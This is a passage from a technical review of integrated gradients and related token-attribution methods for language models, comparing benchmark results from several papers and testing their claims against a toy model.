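where $z_i$ are the logits. The expression in brackets is the gradient of $\log p_t$, so the two gradients differ only by the factor $p_t$, which is the same for every input token. Along an integration path, however, $p_t$ changes, and integrating the probability gives less weight to points where it is low.

### Flatness inside the network

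Logits can flatten too, for example when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token. The evidence for this in language models is patchy. In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) plotted a classifier's output along the straight path for 100 questions from TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, and found a flat region. But they plotted softmax probabilities, so the flatness may come from the softmax rather than the logits.

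Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, studied a connection between two components of GPT-2. They moved an activation in a straight line between its values on two prompts, and the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. These boundaries are rough because they used only five steps. The result fits the evidence that models treat many blends of two tokens almost like the token with the larger share, which would make the score flat near both texts and steep in between.

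Liu and colleagues, who developed Jacobian Scopes, measured gradients along the path from zero vectors to a text in LLaMA-3.2. The gradients were large near zero, which might suggest that the model saturates on the way to the text. But normalisation can produce the same pattern. If scaling all the embeddings by $\alpha$ left the score unchanged, the chain rule would give

$$\nabla s(\alpha e) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla s(e),$$

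so the gradient at $\alpha = 0.05$ would be 20 times as long as the gradient at the text, although no feature had saturated.

Trained networks can become nearly insensitive to the scale of their input. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that a model made only of normalisation and attention layers easily learned to ignore scale. In a full transformer, the residual stream carries information about scale past the normalisation, but the trained model reduced the influence of that information by making the attention outputs longer than the vectors in the stream. A score that stays flat as all the embeddings shrink may therefore just be insensitive to scale.

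Gradient times input suffers most from this insensitivity, because it measures the effect of scaling. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, compared its total before and after a normalisation step. If $V$ is the variance of the step's input and $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero, then

$$\text{total before} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + V}\times\text{total after}.$$

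With $V = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains after the step, so whatever reaches the embeddings must come mainly through the residual stream.

Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step as constants, then compute gradient times input as usual, without integration or curvature. They report better explanations than ordinary gradient times input gives, with no extra computation. But the altered gradient can be worse at predicting swaps. In the version of the toy model that rescales embeddings to length 1, treating the length as constant improves the estimate for replacing "good" with "bad" from 0 to −0.692, where the true change is −1.705. For replacing "good" with "fine", it worsens the estimate from +0.035 to −0.173, where the true change is +0.036.

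### How a flat stretch adds noise

Stretches of the path where the score hardly changes can still add large amounts to the integrated gradients of individual features. By completeness, the contributions from such a stretch sum to almost zero across all features, but this can happen because large positive and negative contributions cancel.

Miglani and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers, using 2,500 photographs, a zero baseline and 200 steps. They differentiated logits, so the output softmax had no influence. For each photograph, they split the path at the point where the logit had reached 90% of its total rise and computed the attributions from each part separately. The part after the split accounts for only 10% of the sum of the attributions, but its attribution vector was longer than that of the part before it. The table gives the ratio of the two lengths.

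| Network | Share of the path before the split, % | Length of attributions after the split ÷ before | Faithfulness, part before the split | Faithfulness, full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28 | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 38 | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 49 | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.128 |

The faithfulness score compares the effects of blacking out the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels, and higher is better. Using only the steep part improved the score in all three networks. The flat part's attributions also looked noisier, and in Inception-v3 their cosine similarity with the steep part's attributions was only 0.26.

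The toy model shows how this can happen. On the path from the zero vector to "good", $e_1$ is always three times $e_2$, so adding $e_1 - 3e_2$ to the score doesn't change it anywhere on the path. But the addition raises the attribution of the first coordinate from 0.723 to 2.223 and lowers that of the second from 0.241 to −1.259, leaving their sum at 0.964. The added gradient is the same all along the path, so the flat stretch near "good" contributes as much to these changes as an equally long steep stretch.

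Attributions in GPT-2 become unreliable because of gradients that are large but nearly perpendicular to the path. Zhang and colleagues blame near-zero gradients, but these add almost nothing to an average. They replace the straight line with a path that follows the model's gradients, and report gains of up to 17.7% in how well the connections they select reproduce the model's behaviour. But they still multiply the average gradient by the straight displacement, so completeness no longer holds in general.

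Zhuo and Ge also use a curved path, together with a new baseline. In a deletion test on TREC, where lower is better, plain gradients scored 0.189, ordinary integrated gradients 0.159 and their method 0.140. So integration from a zero baseline improved on the plain gradient for this text classifier, despite the flat stretch.

### Integrated gradients on six language models

The most direct test on models that generate text is Liu and colleagues' benchmark. It has two tasks with 1,000 passages each: predicting the last word of a story passage from the LAMBADA dataset, and predicting the last word of an English translation of a German text. Liu and colleagues ranked the input tokens by their influence on the correct word's logit, once with integrated gradients and once with gradient times input. They then replaced each method's top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how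 far the correct word's log-probability fell. They repeated the test with a padding token instead of zeros.

The table gives the drop combined over the three percentages, and a larger drop means the method found more influential tokens. The standard errors are mostly about 0.01 with zero vectors and 0.01 to 0.03 with padding.

| Model and task | Integrated gradients, zeros | Gradient times input, zeros | Integrated gradients, padding | Gradient times input, padding |
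|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, stories | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, stories | 1.71 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | 1.36 | 1.35 | 2.08 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
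| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B, stories | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Gemma-3 4B, stories | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 1.34 | 1.17 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

With zero vectors, integrated gradients were clearly better than gradient times input in one of the 12 cases, within 0.01 of it in five and clearly worse in six. This is a poor result for a method that takes 20 times as much computation, especially since the test replaces removed tokens with the method's own baseline, which should favor it. With padding, integrated gradients were never better by more than 0.01, and they were clearly worse in all four LLaMA cases.

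Integrated gradients clearly won only on translation in Gemma-3 4B, where they also beat all three Jacobian Scopes. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's mixture of local and global attention may be responsible. But the advantage disappeared with padding, so it may have more to do with how this model processes zero vectors.

The comparison with the plain length of the gradient was closer. Integrated gradients did better in five of the 12 cases with zero vectors, including all four with Qwen2.5, and worse in seven.

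Liu and colleagues traced the problem in one example, where LLaMA-3.2 predicted the word "liberal". The gradient at the actual text highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients assigned most of the influence to the first few tokens. Near the zero baseline, the gradient was concentrated on those tokens and faded roughly exponentially with position. They attribute this to attention sinks, which are early positions that receive a lot of attention regardless of what they contain. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

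If the model merely ignored scale, its gradients would be longer near zero but point the same way, and the ranking of tokens would not change. The changing pattern is evidence that the model computes something different on the faded text. Liu and colleagues think this probably explains the weak benchmark results, though they examined the path in detail for only one sentence.

Their version of integrated gradients also scores a token by the length of its vector of attributions, whereas the usual version adds up the attributions of the token's coordinates. In the toy model, adding $e_1 - 3e_2$ leaves the usual score for "good" at 0.964 but raises the length from 0.762 to 2.555. Their version therefore keeps noise within a token that would cancel in the sum. They also score gradient times input by length, but that method has no path along which to accumulate such noise.

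A different baseline might also help, such as the mask token in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Ordinary masked training includes both ends of the path from the mask to a token but not the blends in between, although the paper describes the whole path as states the model trained on.

### A steering experiment with the opposite result

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, found that integrated gradients worked best in a language model. Their aim was to steer a model away from false or toxic answers. For 50 example questions, they computed how much each token contributed to the score

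$$\log P(\text{preferred answer}) - \log P(\text{dispreferred answer}).$$

They replaced the three tokens that most favoured each answer with a baseline, recorded how the model's hidden states changed, and combined the changes into one steering vector per layer. They then added these vectors to the hidden states while the model answered new questions. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B for different ways of choosing the tokens.

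| How they chose the tokens | TruthfulQA, % | Toxigen, % | FaithEval, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

Nguyen and colleagues chose integrated gradients because plain gradients can shrink when a model is confident. The results are consistent with this, but SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, achieved nearly two-thirds of integrated gradients' average gain over the plain gradient and did slightly better on FaithEval. SmoothGrad doesn't follow a path from a baseline, so much of the benefit may come from averaging out noise rather than from moving away from inputs where the gradient is small.

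The experiment differs from Liu and colleagues' in several ways that could explain the disagreement. It uses the usual sum over coordinates, which keeps the sign needed to tell which answer a token favours. Its score is a contrast between two answers, which removes some of the softmax's flatness. It compares integrated gradients with the plain gradient rather than with gradient times input, so part of the gain may come from multiplying by the embedding.

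The two experiments also measure different things. Steering accuracy shows whether the chosen tokens produced a useful vector, which also depends on the later steps. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing tokens with strongly negative attributions made the model favour the preferred answer, and that removing those with strongly positive ones did the reverse. This supports integrated gradients as a way to find influential tokens, but they don't report the same check for other methods. Liu and colleagues' benchmark is the more relevant test of how well a method finds the tokens a prediction depends on.

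*GRAINS* also integrates coarsely, with only five steps. In the toy model, five steps give "good" an attribution of 0.776 instead of 0.964. That is still much closer than the 0.141 from gradient times input, so a few steps can correct most of the error when the score changes smoothly.

### Adding second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, propose using curvature where the gradient vanishes. They argue from the Taylor expansion that if the gradient is zero, only the second-order term can explain a change in the score. This holds for the exact expansion, which takes the second derivatives at an unknown point between the actual input and the changed one. But HETA computes them at the actual input, where the score may be so flat that the curvature is small too.

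In the toy model, the gradient at "good" predicts a change of −0.141 for a swap to "film", and the curvature there adds −0.272. After rounding, the second-order estimate is −0.414, against a true change of −0.964. That recovers 43% of the effect, but the correction weakens as saturation increases. If the coordinates of "good" added up to 4 instead of 2, the second-order estimate for the same swap would be −0.027, against a true change of −0.999. On a flat stretch, such as the one in Sundararajan and colleagues' one-variable example, the second and all higher derivatives are zero.

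Pramanik and colleagues illustrate their argument with the function $\log(1+e^u)$, whose first and second derivatives are both nearly zero when $u$ is far below zero. At $u = -10$, both are about 0.000045. Moving from there to $u = 10$ raises the function by 10, but the second-order estimate of the increase is only 0.01.

HETA doesn't use the curvature to estimate the effect of any particular edit. Its score for token $i$ is

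$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

where $M_i$ measures how much information attention carries from the token to the predicted position, $S_i$ is the size of the curvature with respect to the token's embedding, and $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked. Pramanik and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

The curvature term can be zero for an influential token. At "film" in the toy model, tanh is at its steepest but has no curvature, so $S_i$ is 0. Yet replacing "film" with "good" changes the score by 0.964. The term also uses only the second derivatives within one token's embedding, so it omits interactions between tokens. The masking term $I_i$ could make up for both problems, but it requires running the model for each token. Pramanik and colleagues report that removing any of the three parts lowers performance, which suggests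 that curvature contributes something.

The main results for HETA are hard to interpret. One test joins a passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. Attributions are scaled to sum to 1, and the score is the science passage's share minus the story's share. HETA's attributions can't be negative, so its score can't exceed 1 under this definition, but the reported scores for four models range from 4.25 to 5.10. An additional rescaling might explain this, but without knowing what it was, readers can't tell how large HETA's advantage is.

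The other benchmarks perturb the input according to the attributions and measure how much the output changes. On one task with GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 and no other method scored above 2.05. For Llama-3.1-70B, however, four of the nine other methods have exactly the same score on all three datasets for one of these measures, which is unlikely if the results are independent.

Zhang and Wang's tests on internal activations are better evidence about curvature, because they compared each corrected estimate with the exact effect. The correction usually helped in these tests, but not always.
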